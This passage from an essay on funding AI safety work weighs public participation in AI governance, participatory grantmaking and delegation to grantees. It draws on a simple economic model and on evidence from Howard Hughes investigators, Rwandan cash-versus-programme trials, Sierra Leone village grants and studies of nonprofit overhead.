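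This went further than the 2023 grants because it changed the rules for OpenAI's products, but it was still consultation. OpenAI says it did not check the final proposals with participants, so they could not object if it had misunderstood them. Participants had also judged individual answers without seeing the wider risks that OpenAI's reviewers considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a fair reason not to adopt every popular proposal, but OpenAI could have explained those risks to the participants and asked again.

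Meta has widened its forums to more countries and companies. In October 2024 it consulted 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa about AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a forum that November with 503 people in India and the United States. Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash were partners. A shared forum has an advantage over a company's own because each firm can see what the public told its competitors and may find that harder to ignore.

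The Collective Intelligence Project has continued its own international series, Global Dialogues. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says the project developed one round with the industry forum to explore how much people would trust AI agents. The project believes AI laboratories alone shouldn't decide how agents evolve. A nonprofit running a standing series could at least ask questions that no developer would choose, but it can't make a developer act on the answers.

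### Participation as decoration or free labour

Critics say these exercises give a company the appearance of public approval without any loss of control. They also call the exercises extractive, because the company takes people's time and knowledge and keeps most of the benefit.

Mona Sloane and her colleagues make both complaints in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data or test a model are working, whether or not the company recognises it, and calling them participants can hide that nobody has paid or credited them properly. According to Groves and colleagues, Sloane's team warns that companies may exploit disadvantaged groups in this way while claiming to put them at the centre.

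In *Power to the People?*, Abeba Birhane and her colleagues write that participation can improve an algorithm's performance, improve the process of building it, or let a community explore what it wants. They think including communities may advance justice, but they acknowledge that people may help build a product that harms them. For example, members of a minority might help a system understand their speech, then find that the police are using the system to monitor their calls.

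Interviews that Groves and her co-authors conducted in late 2022 and early 2023 support some of this. Nine of the 12 interviewees worked in commercial AI laboratories. One employee of a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Others said that participation was expensive, that no particular team was responsible for it, and that companies had little reason to publish what they learned. The researchers concluded that these companies' scattered efforts gave participants no decision-making power. Twelve interviews can't show how common the abuses are. But most interviewees were already interested in participation, so if anything they probably worked in the more receptive parts of the industry.

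The developers partly agree. In its 2023 call, OpenAI named "participation washing" as a danger and described its efforts as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. Anthropic published a long list of its own judgement calls, including some it thought were mistakes. Meta lets Stanford publish the results of its forums. According to Broxmeyer's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), the company shares them so that other companies, researchers and governments can benefit.

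I think this openness answers much of the charge of decoration, because outsiders can compare what people asked for with what a company did. The answer would be fuller if each developer committed in advance to publish a reason for every recommendation it rejected. Openness does little about extraction. To address that, developers would have to pay participants properly and give them some say over how the company uses their contributions.

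### Letting people control a budget

It is much easier for developers to give a panel of citizens control of a grant budget than control of a model. A bad grant wastes a limited sum and harms few people. With a model, the company is legally responsible for its product and may need to change a rule overnight. Yet the developers' best-known experiments have all been about model behaviour, although participants in one of the Nonprofit Commission's listening sessions asked for shared control of resources.

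In participatory grantmaking, the funder fixes the total and the broad purpose, then recruits a panel from the people affected. The funder's staff check that applicants are eligible and that their budgets add up. Panel members read the proposals, question the applicants and vote. Anyone with a connection to an applicant leaves the room. The funder pays the applicants the panel chooses. Some funds have no separate panel. FRIDA, which supports young feminist groups, has had applicants vote on one another's proposals.

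A charity's board remains legally responsible for its money, so it must keep the power to refuse grants that are unlawful or outside its mission. If it can also refuse grants it dislikes, the panel is only advisory.

Suppose a developer gives $1 million for independent testing of chatbots' housing advice and lets 15 tenants choose the projects. Paying each tenant $30 an hour for 40 hours would cost $18,000. A facilitator, interpreters, childcare and two nonvoting technical advisers might cost another $60,000, bringing the total to $78,000, or just under 8% of the budget. This is a substantial overhead for a small fund, but the panel might notice, for instance, that all the proposals test only English answers in a city where many tenants speak Spanish.

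As with any fund that is meant to be independent, the developer should pay in the full amount before the panel meets.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows how a community can control a project by running it itself. The broadcaster had decades of archived recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted software to transcribe them. Commercial speech recognition was not much use because technology companies had invested little in the language.

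Karen Hao described the project in MIT Technology Review in 2022. Te Hiku needed many recordings of people reading known sentences aloud, so it asked Māori speakers to make them. In ten days, about 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours of speech, which Te Hiku used to build its own speech recognition model. People gave their time to an organisation they knew, for a purpose many of them shared. A foreign company would probably have struggled to get the same response even if it had paid.

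Te Hiku then kept control of the data. It lets others use the recordings only if they respect Māori values, stay within the contributors' consent and pass benefits back to Māori people. It based these terms on *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori principle of guardianship. The terms address the charge of extraction because they give the people who supplied the data a say in its later uses and a claim on the proceeds.

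Te Hiku started with advantages that many communities lack: an established organisation, a large archive, staff with technical skills and a clear problem that its community cared about. A group of tenants scattered across a city may have none of these. A developer that wanted more projects like this one would probably have to pay for staff and equipment for several years first, and accept that the community might then refuse to share its data with the developer.

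### Who would hold the power

A funder that gives a community control must decide who speaks for it. If the community is tenants facing eviction, staff at a tenants' organisation know the law and the common problems, but they usually aren't facing eviction themselves, and their organisation may want a grant. Elected leaders have a mandate, but often from people who voted on other issues. Drawing names by lot avoids these problems, but it works only if the funder has a list of the people affected. The funder could combine these methods by giving most seats on a panel to tenants drawn by lot from recent eviction cases and a few to tenants' organisations.

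The choice of method also affects how easily an organised group can take over. If a fund lets anyone vote online, a landlords' association or a charity can mobilise its members and win. OpenAI's 2023 call listed manipulation by special interests as one thing that can undermine a democratic process. Development agencies have met the same problem when letting villages choose their own projects, since local elites may dominate the meetings. A random sample resists such takeovers well because nobody can arrange to be picked. But a random sample of the whole public contains few people who suffer a particular harm, so the funder may need to give them extra seats. OpenAI made a similar suggestion for questions that involve minority groups.

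The developer is the best-organised interest in most of these exercises. It pays for the process, often chooses the question, and can stop funding an exercise whose results it dislikes. Rules that guard only against activists would leave the developer's influence unchecked. The panel should be able to add questions to the agenda, and someone other than the developer should recruit its members and technical advisers.

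There are also questions that few residents can judge. A panel of tenants, for example, would have little basis for choosing between two proposals to study the internal workings of a model. Even specialists find this work hard. Anthropic's team doubted that it could have trained its models without close help from the people who invented the method. Meta's forums show that ordinary people can learn a good deal in a weekend, but learning enough to choose among research methods takes much longer.

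The sensible response is to divide the decision between tenants and researchers. Tenants can decide which failures matter most and how many wrong answers they would tolerate in return for free advice at any hour. Researchers can then work out how to measure those failures and explain their choices to the panel. This works well for the safety of products that people use or encounter in daily life, but less well for basic alignment research, which is only remotely connected to anyone's experience.

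For the most severe risks, such as an AI system that helps someone start a pandemic, the affected community is everybody. No local organisation has a special claim to represent everybody, and a random sample of the public would do so about as well as any group could. People in the sample could say how much risk they would accept in exchange for a more capable model, which is a question about values, though they couldn't pick the best biosecurity project. Developers did not ask that question about risk in the exercises described here.

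## Who is better placed to choose the work

Community groups and laboratories have much the same complaint about distant funders, which is that they lack the knowledge of people closer to the work. A tenants' group may know which chatbot answers frighten people, and a laboratory may find a better research question in the third month of a project. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this argument about the central planning of whole economies.

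### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek asked whether one central authority or many separate people should plan how a society uses its resources. He thought the answer depended on the kind of knowledge the planning required. He conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose them. But people also rely on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. These facts change constantly, and statisticians leave them out when they group together things that differ in important ways. Hayek concluded that a central planner would have to leave decisions that depend on such facts to the "man on the spot".

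A legal aid director, for example, knows which clients she turned away this week. She could tell a foundation, but she would first have to realise that it would want to know.

A funder can also cite Hayek in reply. Hayek wrote that the man on the spot can't decide from local knowledge alone, because his plans have to fit with everyone else's. In a market, he can get most of the other information he needs from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

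Research questions have no prices, so a laboratory doesn't pay more to study a crowded topic. If nine laboratories are already studying how to catch chatbots that lie, a tenth can join them at no extra cost. A funder that reads all ten proposals can see the duplication. It can also see that four teams failed in the same way. If nobody has applied to study an important problem, the funder can see that too, and has good reason to issue a call for proposals.

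However, a funder can often share what it knows. It could publish a list of the projects it has paid for, including the failures, so that applicants can adjust their plans. It is harder for the director to share knowledge with the funder, because the director would have to keep writing reports.

### A model with two numbers

Economists often study this kind of disagreement with a simple model of delegation. Here, every possible project lies on a line from 0, for pure theory, to 20, for tests of products already on sale. One point on the line would serve the funder's aims best, but only the recipient has the facts needed to locate it. The funder's best guess is 10, and the true point varies around that guess with a standard deviation, σ, of 3. The recipient would rather do a project a fixed distance, b, from the best point, perhaps because it finds theory more interesting.

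The funder's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen project and the best one, so a miss of 4 units is four times as bad as a miss of 2. If the funder chooses, it picks 10, and its expected loss is the variance of what it doesn't know:

expected loss when the funder chooses = σ²

If the recipient chooses, the project always lands b units from the funder's ideal:

loss when the recipient chooses = b²

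The funder should therefore delegate when b² is smaller than σ². With σ = 3 and b = 2, it loses 9 by choosing and 4 by delegating, so it should delegate even though the recipient never picks exactly the project the funder would have wanted. If b = 4 instead, it loses 16 by delegating and should choose for itself.

The model can also account for the reply that funders see many cases. Suppose the best project depends partly on something only the funder knows, such as what nine other laboratories are doing, and that this part has a standard deviation of τ and is unrelated to what the recipient knows. The expected loss is still σ² if the funder chooses, but it is now b² + τ² if the recipient does.

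| | σ = 3, b = 2 | σ = 3, b = 4 | σ = 3, b = 2, τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the funder chooses | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Expected loss if the recipient chooses | 4 | 16 | 13 |
| Better placed to choose | Recipient | Funder | Funder, unless it shares what it knows |

In the last column, the funder could cut the loss from 13 to 4 by telling the recipient what it knows and then delegating, unless that knowledge is too confidential or dangerous to share.

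### What the model leaves out

A funder's third option is to ask the recipient what would be best and then decide. But a laboratory that prefers theory has a reason to exaggerate the promise of theory. An experienced funder will discount what it hears, and will lose some useful information along with the exaggeration. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that delegating is better than asking as long as the conflict of aims isn't too large relative to the funder's uncertainty.

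Dessein also finds that someone who delegates usually does worse by keeping a veto, unless the conflict is extreme. One possible reason is that a recipient who fears a veto will propose whatever is likely to pass, much like the appeasement that the Nonprofit Commission warned about.

The simple model also assumes that the recipient already knows which project is best, but in practice it has to do work to find out. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They find that giving subordinates more real authority encourages initiative but reduces their superior's control. A laboratory that expects its funder to overrule it has little reason to spend a month looking for a better question.

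Aghion and Tirole list overload and the urgency of decisions among the things that affect who has real authority. A programme officer with 80 project grants has the formal right to refuse any change of plan, but she doesn't have time to study each request and will probably approve most of them. Her grantees therefore have more freedom than their contracts give them, though they can't count on it.

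Freedom can also affect what a recipient chooses to learn. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* models an expert who decides what to investigate before anyone makes a choice. If the expert also makes the final decision, he learns which option is best for himself and chooses it. A laboratory with complete freedom might therefore become very good at predicting which projects will lead to prestigious papers, and learn less about which ones would prevent harm.

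The hardest practical problem is estimating σ and b. A funder can estimate b from an established laboratory's past choices, but a new laboratory has few to judge by. A funder is also likely to overrate its own knowledge and so set σ too low. The evidence from science and development aid is useful mainly because it shows what happened when funders gave up some control over which work to fund.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

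The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research charity, appoints biomedical scientists for several years at a time and lets them study what they like. It tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research funder, mostly pays for projects that applicants have described in advance. Its funding has shorter review cycles, and a scientist whose project disappoints may struggle to renew a grant.

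*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. It gives more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier careers most resembled the investigators'. It then compares how each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any fixed difference between the groups.

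The investigators' total output rose by 39% relative to the comparison group, and their output of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by 96%. They also produced 35% more flops, defined as papers that were cited less than the scientist's least-cited work from before the appointment, after adjusting for age. Judging by the subject keywords on their papers, the investigators also changed direction more.

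Azoulay and colleagues take the rise in both hits and flops as a sign that freedom encouraged scientists to take risks. They reason that if the institute had merely picked rising stars, those scientists should have had fewer flops. But the investigators published more papers of every kind. If flops rose by 35% and total output by 39%, the share of papers that flopped barely changed. The increase in top papers is better evidence because it was far larger than the increase in output.

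The institute didn't choose its investigators at random, which limits what anyone can infer from the study. Its reviewers look for people on the verge of important work, and they may hear about promising results before publication. The researchers could match scientists on their past papers and funding, but not on what a reviewer had heard at a conference. The institute's support is also generous, and its investigators can also hold NIH grants. So some of the difference may come from having more money rather than from being free to choose how to use it.

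Other scientists may also cite investigators more because of the institute's prestige. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang tested this in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014) using papers that investigators had published before their appointments. An appointment can't improve a paper that already exists, so any extra citations must come from the scientist's new status. They found only a small, short-lived increase, so prestige probably explains only a little of the 96%.

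### Newer studies of scientists

Later research suggests that funding people may not always work better than funding projects. In *Funding Model and Creativity in Science* (2018), Wang, Lee and Walsh compared Japanese research funded by competitive project grants with research funded by block funding, which universities pass on to their own staff without a contest over projects. Papers funded by competitive grants were more novel on average. This pattern held for high-status researchers, such as senior men, but block funding appeared to serve junior researchers and women better. One possible reason is that reviewers are more willing to back an unusual proposal from a famous researcher. The study is observational, so the results may also reflect which kind of funding scientists with unusual ideas sought.

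*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked American academics how they would respond to hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure. The effects on research strategy were small overall. Myers and Tham concluded that the design of a grant probably matters more for who applies than for what the winners then do. People may behave differently with real money, but the random variation removes the selection problem that affects the Howard Hughes comparison.

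These results should worry a developer that hopes to copy the Howard Hughes model with young safety researchers. Howard Hughes investigators already had established reputations, whereas a 26-year-old with a two-year unrestricted fellowship still needs a job afterwards and will probably choose work that helps her get one.

The NIH sometimes chooses a topic itself and invites applications on it. Myers, in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change direction, and found that even a small shift is expensive. Scientists spend years acquiring skills and equipment, much of which loses value when they change topics. But the calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

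A funder can direct research successfully, but it should expect to pay extra to do so. It might get more for its money by asking people to do work close to what they already do. For example, a software tester who knows how programs fail is a better prospect for work on coding agents than on the theory of incentives.

### A nutrition programme against cash

An experiment that compares a funder's choices with a recipient's should spend the same amount on both. *Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2023) did this with Gikuriro, a child nutrition programme in rural Rwanda funded by USAID, then the American government's main aid agency. The programme taught families about nutrition and hygiene, distributed seeds and small livestock through farming schools, and set up savings groups. The researchers randomly assigned 74 villages to the programme and 100 to cash from the charity GiveDirectly,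 while 74 received neither during the study. They followed poor households with young children or a pregnant or breastfeeding woman, and households with a malnourished child.

Nobody could know exactly what the programme would cost until it had run, so the researchers also varied the amount of cash at random. Households received an average of about $41, $84 or $117, depending on their village, and a fourth group received more than $500. The programme turned out to cost about $142 for each household it reached, or $124 for each eligible household once the researchers allowed for those that didn't take part. The researchers then fitted a line through the results for the different cash amounts to estimate the effect of cash transfers that cost exactly as much as the programme.

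After 13 months, neither the programme nor the equivalent cash had measurably improved children's growth, anaemia or the variety of food that households ate. The programme did, however, more than double savings, while the cash reduced debt by 73% and increased the value of productive assets, such as tools and livestock, by 30%. Households in the programme consumed about 19% less than they would have with the cash.

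The choice between saving and repaying debt illustrates Hayek's point. The savings groups typically paid about 5% interest a year, while borrowers paid an average of 22% to microfinance lenders and could pay more than 60% to informal ones. A family with one of these loans would usually gain more by repaying it than by saving. Each family knew what it owed, but the programme's designers had built savings groups for everyone.

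However, USAID mainly wanted better-nourished children, and the families' choices did no more for child growth than the agency's did. Cash did more to improve the families' lives by their own standards. The families' aims differed from USAID's, so b in the model was not zero.

Cash also did better partly because it cost less to deliver. In the group that received $117, the transfer cost $145 per household, so about 80% of the money reached the family. A household that joined every part of Gikuriro received training and goods worth about $70, half of what the programme cost. Even a donor with perfect judgement would struggle to make up that difference. The trial therefore can't show how much of the result came from better choices and how much from lower overheads.

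The cash was not quite a pure test of free choice either, because GiveDirectly gave recipients a flyer about the importance of child nutrition. Families could ignore it, and many evidently spent the money on other things. Cash also reached households sooner, so by the final survey families had typically had about 12 months of cash but only eight or nine months of the programme.

The largest transfers, which cost $567 per household, did improve diets and modestly improved children's growth. Two of 1,200 children died, compared with 13 of 2,596 in the villages without aid, but these numbers are small enough to treat with caution. McIntosh and Zeitlin had no equally expensive version of the programme to compare with the large transfers, but they note that a similar programme in neighbouring Burundi, which cost at least $676 per beneficiary, was highly effective. For a donor offering $100, the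 amount may matter more than who chooses how to spend it.

### Job training against cash

McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022), in *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness*, ran a second trial with 1,848 poor and underemployed young Rwandans who had all said they wanted job training. Public lotteries assigned them to a USAID training programme, to cash, to both or to neither. The programme taught work skills, how to start a business and particular trades.

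After 18 months, trainees worked more productive hours, had more savings and assets, and reported greater well-being. But a cash transfer of equal cost did more for income, consumption, assets and well-being. Training did better only on business knowledge. This comparison is a little less certain than the nutrition trial's, because training cost only $332 per person while the smallest transfer cost $394, so the researchers had to extrapolate to estimate the effect of a $332 transfer.

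| | Nutrition programme | Job training |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Poor households in 248 villages | 1,848 underemployed young people |
| First results | After 13 months | After 18 months |
| Where the programme did better | Savings | Business knowledge |
| Where equivalent cash did better | Consumption, debt and assets | Income, consumption, assets and well-being |
| Later results | No untreated group left to compare | No detectable difference after 3.5 years |

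Innovations for Poverty Action's *Are Training Programs Better Than Cash Transfers* (2022) reports that the advantage of cash was no longer statistically detectable after three and a half years, by which time about half of the benefits of both approaches had faded. A real difference may have remained but been too small for the study to find. Still, a funder who looked only at the first survey would have been too confident in cash.

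Raising the transfer from about $410 to $750 brought few extra benefits. Adding training to a medium-sized transfer worked better than giving a larger transfer at about the same total cost. So once recipients have enough money to act on what they know, a donor may do more good by offering something specific that they can't easily buy. For a small AI laboratory, that might be supervised access to an unreleased model.

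### Village projects in Sierra Leone

A community has to agree on choices that a household can mostly make for itself. Community-driven development gives a village money for local projects and lets residents choose them, usually with rules to stop a few powerful people from taking over. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) tested a programme of this kind in Sierra Leone called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio).

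The researchers randomly assigned half of 236 villages to the programme. Each village in the programme received grants worth about $4,700 in total, or roughly $100 per household. Facilitators helped residents plan projects and pressed for women and young people to take part. The programme's supporters hoped villagers would get used to making decisions together and would carry on doing so after the money ran out.

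The GoBifo villages used the money well, ending up with more and better public facilities and more local trade than the comparison villages. But the researchers found no lasting change in how villages made decisions, whether residents worked together, or what part women and young people played. They measured this partly by giving all the villages new opportunities after the programme, such as vouchers for building materials that a village could use only if it raised some of its own money. The GoBifo villages were no better than the others at using these opportunities.

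The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. They showed that, with so many measures of village life, someone without such a plan could have picked results to argue either that the programme had strengthened local institutions or that it had damaged them.

The comparison villages received no grants, so the trial can't show whether residents chose better than a donor would have with the same budget. It does show that ordinary villagers could choose and complete worthwhile projects, which many donors had doubted. It also suggests that a few years of shared decisions are unlikely to redistribute power in a community.

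The researchers returned to the villages 11 years after the programme began. In *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (2023), Casey, Glennerster, Miguel and Maarten Voors report large, persistent gains in public facilities and market activity, and modest positive effects on institutions. They had also asked experts to forecast the results. Policymakers in Sierra Leone were too optimistic about the programme, while foreign academics were too pessimistic. Neither closeness to the programme nor expertise in such programmes produced accurate forecasts, so a funder would do well to ask both groups for a forecast before deciding which to believe.

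A second follow-up by the same four researchers, *Skill versus Voice in Local Development* (2023), is more directly about who should choose. Chiefs, who tend to be older and have little schooling, normally control village projects. The researchers used a test to identify capable residents and encouraged chiefs to let those residents manage the village's bid in a competition for infrastructure grants. This worked better than either the chiefs' usual control or GoBifo's earlier efforts to make decisions more inclusive.

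The result fits a division of labour in which residents decide what they need and someone with the right skills works out how to get it, much like the one proposed between tenants and researchers for testing chatbots. It doesn't mean that communities should hand everything to the person with the highest test score. The task the researchers set was to prepare a strong bid, which rewards administrative skill, and a good manager may still build a road that most of the village doesn't want.

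### What carries over to AI safety

A Rwandan family lives with the results of how it spends its cash, so it has a strong reason to choose carefully, and a donor who cares about its welfare shares most of its aims. A safety grant, by contrast, buys a public good, which benefits people who neither pay for it nor choose it. If a laboratory spends $200,000 on an elegant study that prevents no harm, its staff may still get a good publication and better jobs. Their aims could therefore differ more from the public's than a family's aims differ from a donor's.

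So the cash trials apply best to grants that help people adapt to AI. A person who has lost work to automation knows whether she needs a course, a car repair or three months' rent. The trials apply less well to the People-First AI Fund, because its grants go to organisations whose directors choose on behalf of other people. A director may know her clients well, but she doesn't suffer from a bad decision as a family spending its own grant does. The trials are very weak evidence for unrestricted research grants.

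The Howard Hughes study is closer to research, but it measures success by citations. Citations are a reasonable guide to progress in biology, where later scientists build on work that is useful. In AI safety, a paper can get thousands of citations because it makes models more capable, or because its method is easy to copy. A test that leads one developer to delay a dangerous release might get very few. The study also covers scientists with long track records, which few people in AI safety have.

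Even so, there is a good reason to give safety researchers more freedom than most project grants allow. Nobody knows which approaches will control systems more capable than today's, and new models can make a plan obsolete within months, so a funder's uncertainty, σ, is unusually large. A funder may also have spent its money wisely on exploratory research even if only one project in 20 produces an important method and the others produce nothing.

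The argument is much weaker for work that somebody needs by a certain date. A government that wants to know whether a model can help a novice make a virus has to specify that question, though it can leave the method to specialists. The nutrition trial's lesson about aims applies more closely here, since recipients may serve their own priorities well without solving the funder's problem.

Villagers in Sierra Leone chose facilities they would use themselves, so they could judge whether a grain store was worth building. Tenants who choose tests of housing chatbots are in a similar position. Given the Sierra Leone results, a developer could reasonably expect community panels like theirs to pick useful projects, but it shouldn't promise that one round of grants will change who holds power over AI.

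None of these studies had a funder that was the source of the danger. USAID had not caused malnutrition in Rwanda, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute doesn't cause the diseases it funds research on. The simple model measures losses against the funder's aims, which is harmless if those aims match the public's. A developer's aims may not match, because it wants to release its models as well as make them safe.

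Suppose the best project for the public lies at a point on the line that only the laboratory can identify, and σ is again 3. The developer would prefer a project 3 units to one side of that point, because it favours research that is unlikely to delay a release. The laboratory prefers one 4 units to the other side, because alarming results bring it attention. If the developer chooses, the public's expected loss is 18, made up of σ², or 9, because the developer doesn't know where the point is, and 3², or 9, because its aims differ from the public's. If the laboratory chooses, the loss is 4², or 16, so the public is slightly better off.

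The developer's aims, however, are 7 units from the laboratory's, so by the developer's own measure delegating produces a loss of 49 and choosing the work a loss of only 9. It could sincerely conclude that the laboratory was too biased to trust with an unrestricted grant, even though the public would prefer the developer to make that grant. A developer's belief that critics have the wrong priorities is therefore poor evidence that it should choose their work.

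An independent intermediary could do better than either. Suppose its aims lie only 1 unit from the public's, and it learns enough from applicants to reduce the standard deviation of what it doesn't know from 3 to 2. The public's expected loss falls to 1² + 2², or 5. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might hand over the choice to an intermediary that has less to lose from the answer, even if the developer knows more about its own models. The developer can still share what it knows as an adviser. However, an intermediary with poor judgement or preferences of its own could easily do worse than the laboratory.

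## What each form of funding does to recipients' capacity

A laboratory that is free to choose its research can still fail if it can't pay its accountant or keep its best researcher. Funders affect a laboratory's capacity through which costs they cover, how long their funding lasts, and how much work they require of applicants.

### How three grants can leave a laboratory short

Suppose a small laboratory wins three one-year project grants, each with $200,000 for direct costs such as researchers' salaries and computing. Its indirect costs equal 25% of its direct costs, but each funder adds only 10% to its grant to cover them.

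| | Each grant | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| True indirect costs (25%) | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Full cost | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| What the funders pay | $220,000 | $660,000 |
| Shortfall | $30,000 | $90,000 |

The laboratory has to find $90,000 elsewhere or go without something, such as a finance manager. A fourth grant on the same terms would increase the shortfall to $120,000, unless the laboratory could take on the work without more office space or management.

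Funders can't fix this without increasing the grant or reducing the direct costs it covers. If they paid the full 25% for indirect costs out of the same $660,000, direct costs would have to fall from $600,000 to $528,000. This would look like 12% less research, but the laboratory could never have delivered the larger amount without a subsidy.

Each of the three funders may want reports in its own format, with its own financial year and cost categories, which makes more work for the administrator nobody is paying for. If the laboratory hires a researcher at $130,000 a year for a grant that ends in June, and the next grant starts in October, it must pay her about $43,000 from its reserves for the four months between them or let her go. If she leaves, the laboratory loses much of its knowledge of how she built its dataset.

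### How often funders underpay

A 25% rate for indirect costs is modest. *Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy* (Eckhart Queenan, Etzel and Prasad, 2016) examined the accounts of 20 well-known nonprofits and found indirect costs that ranged from 21% to 89% of direct costs, with a median of 40%. The median was 25% for charities that serve people directly and 63% for research laboratories. Some of those laboratories need expensive buildings and equipment, so an AI laboratory that rents its computing and charges it to projects probably has a lower rate.

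Most major foundations then paid 15%, and Bridgespan (2019) found that over half of the 15 largest American foundations still paid a flat rate of 15% or less. Some funders now pay more. The Ford Foundation, for example, replaced a 10% cap with a 20% minimum in 2016 and raised the minimum to 25% in 2023, according to Funding for Real Change's *Synthesis report*.

Low rates also waste time and encourage dishonesty. The head of one research nonprofit told Eckhart Queenan and her co-authors that he had set aside two hours for science and spent them negotiating indirect costs. The chief executive of a mentoring charity said she kept two budgets, one with the real numbers and one that showed funders what they wanted to see, which kept them from learning what the work costs.

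The problem extends beyond the United States. Humentum's *Breaking the Starvation Cycle* (2022) examined 286 restricted funding agreements held by 38 national charities in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe. It found that 63% of the agreements paid less than their fair share of administration costs. Half of the charities had enough unrestricted reserves to cover only 21 days' spending or less. For the laboratory with three grants, 21 days' spending is about $43,000, which is only enough to keep one researcher between projects.

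A wider group of 81 charities told Humentum which functions they had to neglect. The most common answer, given by 54%, was safeguarding, which means protecting children and vulnerable adults from harm by an organisation's own staff or programmes. Managers can cut safeguarding for years before anyone notices. In an AI safety laboratory, the equivalent might be computer security.

A group of foundations commissioned Humentum's study because it wanted funders to change, and the sample consisted of charities that already had grants from that group, so the figures may not apply to charities in general. Research by ChiaKo Hung and Jessica Berrett on American arts organisations from 2011 to 2018, reported in The NonProfit Times, offers some independent support. It suggests that donor-restricted gifts harm the charities that receive them, but charities that attract such gifts may differ from others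 in ways that also affect their work.

### What MacKenzie Scott's recipients reported

The largest test of the alternative is MacKenzie Scott's giving, which had reached $26 billion by January 2026 (Lake, 2026). The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American research organisation that advises donors, surveyed her recipients over three years. In the first year, 277 of more than 700 nonprofits responded, and Fortune (2022) reported that 73% were hiring more staff.

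*Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) reports that 813 of 1,894 organisations (43%) answered the last survey, in mid-2024. The median gift was $5 million, equal to 77% of the recipient's budget the year before. Recipients could spend the money on anything, at any time.

Nearly 90% of leaders said the gift had moderately or significantly strengthened their long-term finances. About two-thirds had added staff, though the median was only two people, and almost all of those who hired had kept the new posts. More than a third of leaders said the gift had reduced their burnout, and nearly 40% planned to stay in their jobs longer because of it.

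When Smith Arrillaga and colleagues surveyed 243 foundation leaders, 62% said a main drawback of Scott's approach was the risk of a funding cliff, where an organisation takes on permanent costs and then runs out of money to pay them. But only 7% of recipients expected a lot of difficulty in covering the continuing costs of what they had started, and another 21% expected some. Recipients of gifts made in 2020 had also spent the money slowly, typically using about 60% of it in four years.

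This evidence comes mostly from grateful recipients who might like to receive more money. The researchers could not check whether organisations that had trouble with their gifts were less likely to reply. The Center had received $10 million from Scott, although other donors paid for the study. Recipients also answered before the Trump administration's cuts to nonprofit funding, which, Lake reports, have since put some organisations in danger.

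The survey is also better evidence about finances than about results. Almost a third of recipients collected no information on how the gift affected the people they serve, and most of the rest relied on measures such as the number of clients. Only 2% ran a randomised trial.

Tax returns partly support the financial claims. Two years after the gift, the median recipient's spending had grown by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% at similar nonprofits, and recipients had enough reserves to cover twice as many months of spending.

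### What a stricter comparison found

Harvard researcher Jennifer Walsh reached less favorable conclusions using only tax returns. *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh, 2025) matched each of 567 recipients with four nonprofits that had similar finances and compared how the two groups changed after the gift.

Walsh's results make the funding cliff look more plausible. By the end of the second year after the gift, recipients had increased their spending by a total of 106% of the average gift. They had also raised extra donations and grants worth 64% of it, which left them with about 58%. Walsh calculates that if they kept raising an extra 26% of the average gift and spending an extra 50% each year, the money would run out within five years of the gift. The survey reached the earliest recipients in about their fourth year, so it may have been too early to find a cliff. But the five-year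 figure is a projection, and managers who see their reserves falling can slow their spending.

She also found no sign that restrictions had left these organisations with too little money for administration. After an unrestricted gift, indirect costs remained the same share of spending, even at nonprofits that had depended heavily on restricted money. If funders had been forcing them to spend too little on administration, that share should have risen. This is the best evidence against the claim that project grants leave charities too weak to do their work well.

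This evidence is not conclusive, partly because Scott's staff looked for organisations with stable finances and experienced leaders, which were the least likely to have been underspending on administration. Walsh's test also assumes that a charity free of restrictions would keep dividing its spending the same way as it grew. Larger organisations often need a smaller share of their spending for administration, so a charity whose share stayed the same could still have made up for some past underspending. Tax returns also measure indirect costs badly. When Eckhart Queenan and colleagues compared the returns of eight nonprofits with their own analysis of the accounts, the figures often didn't match.

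Walsh's estimate suggests an increase in reserves relative to spending, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change. This result is weaker than the survey team's finding but consistent with it.

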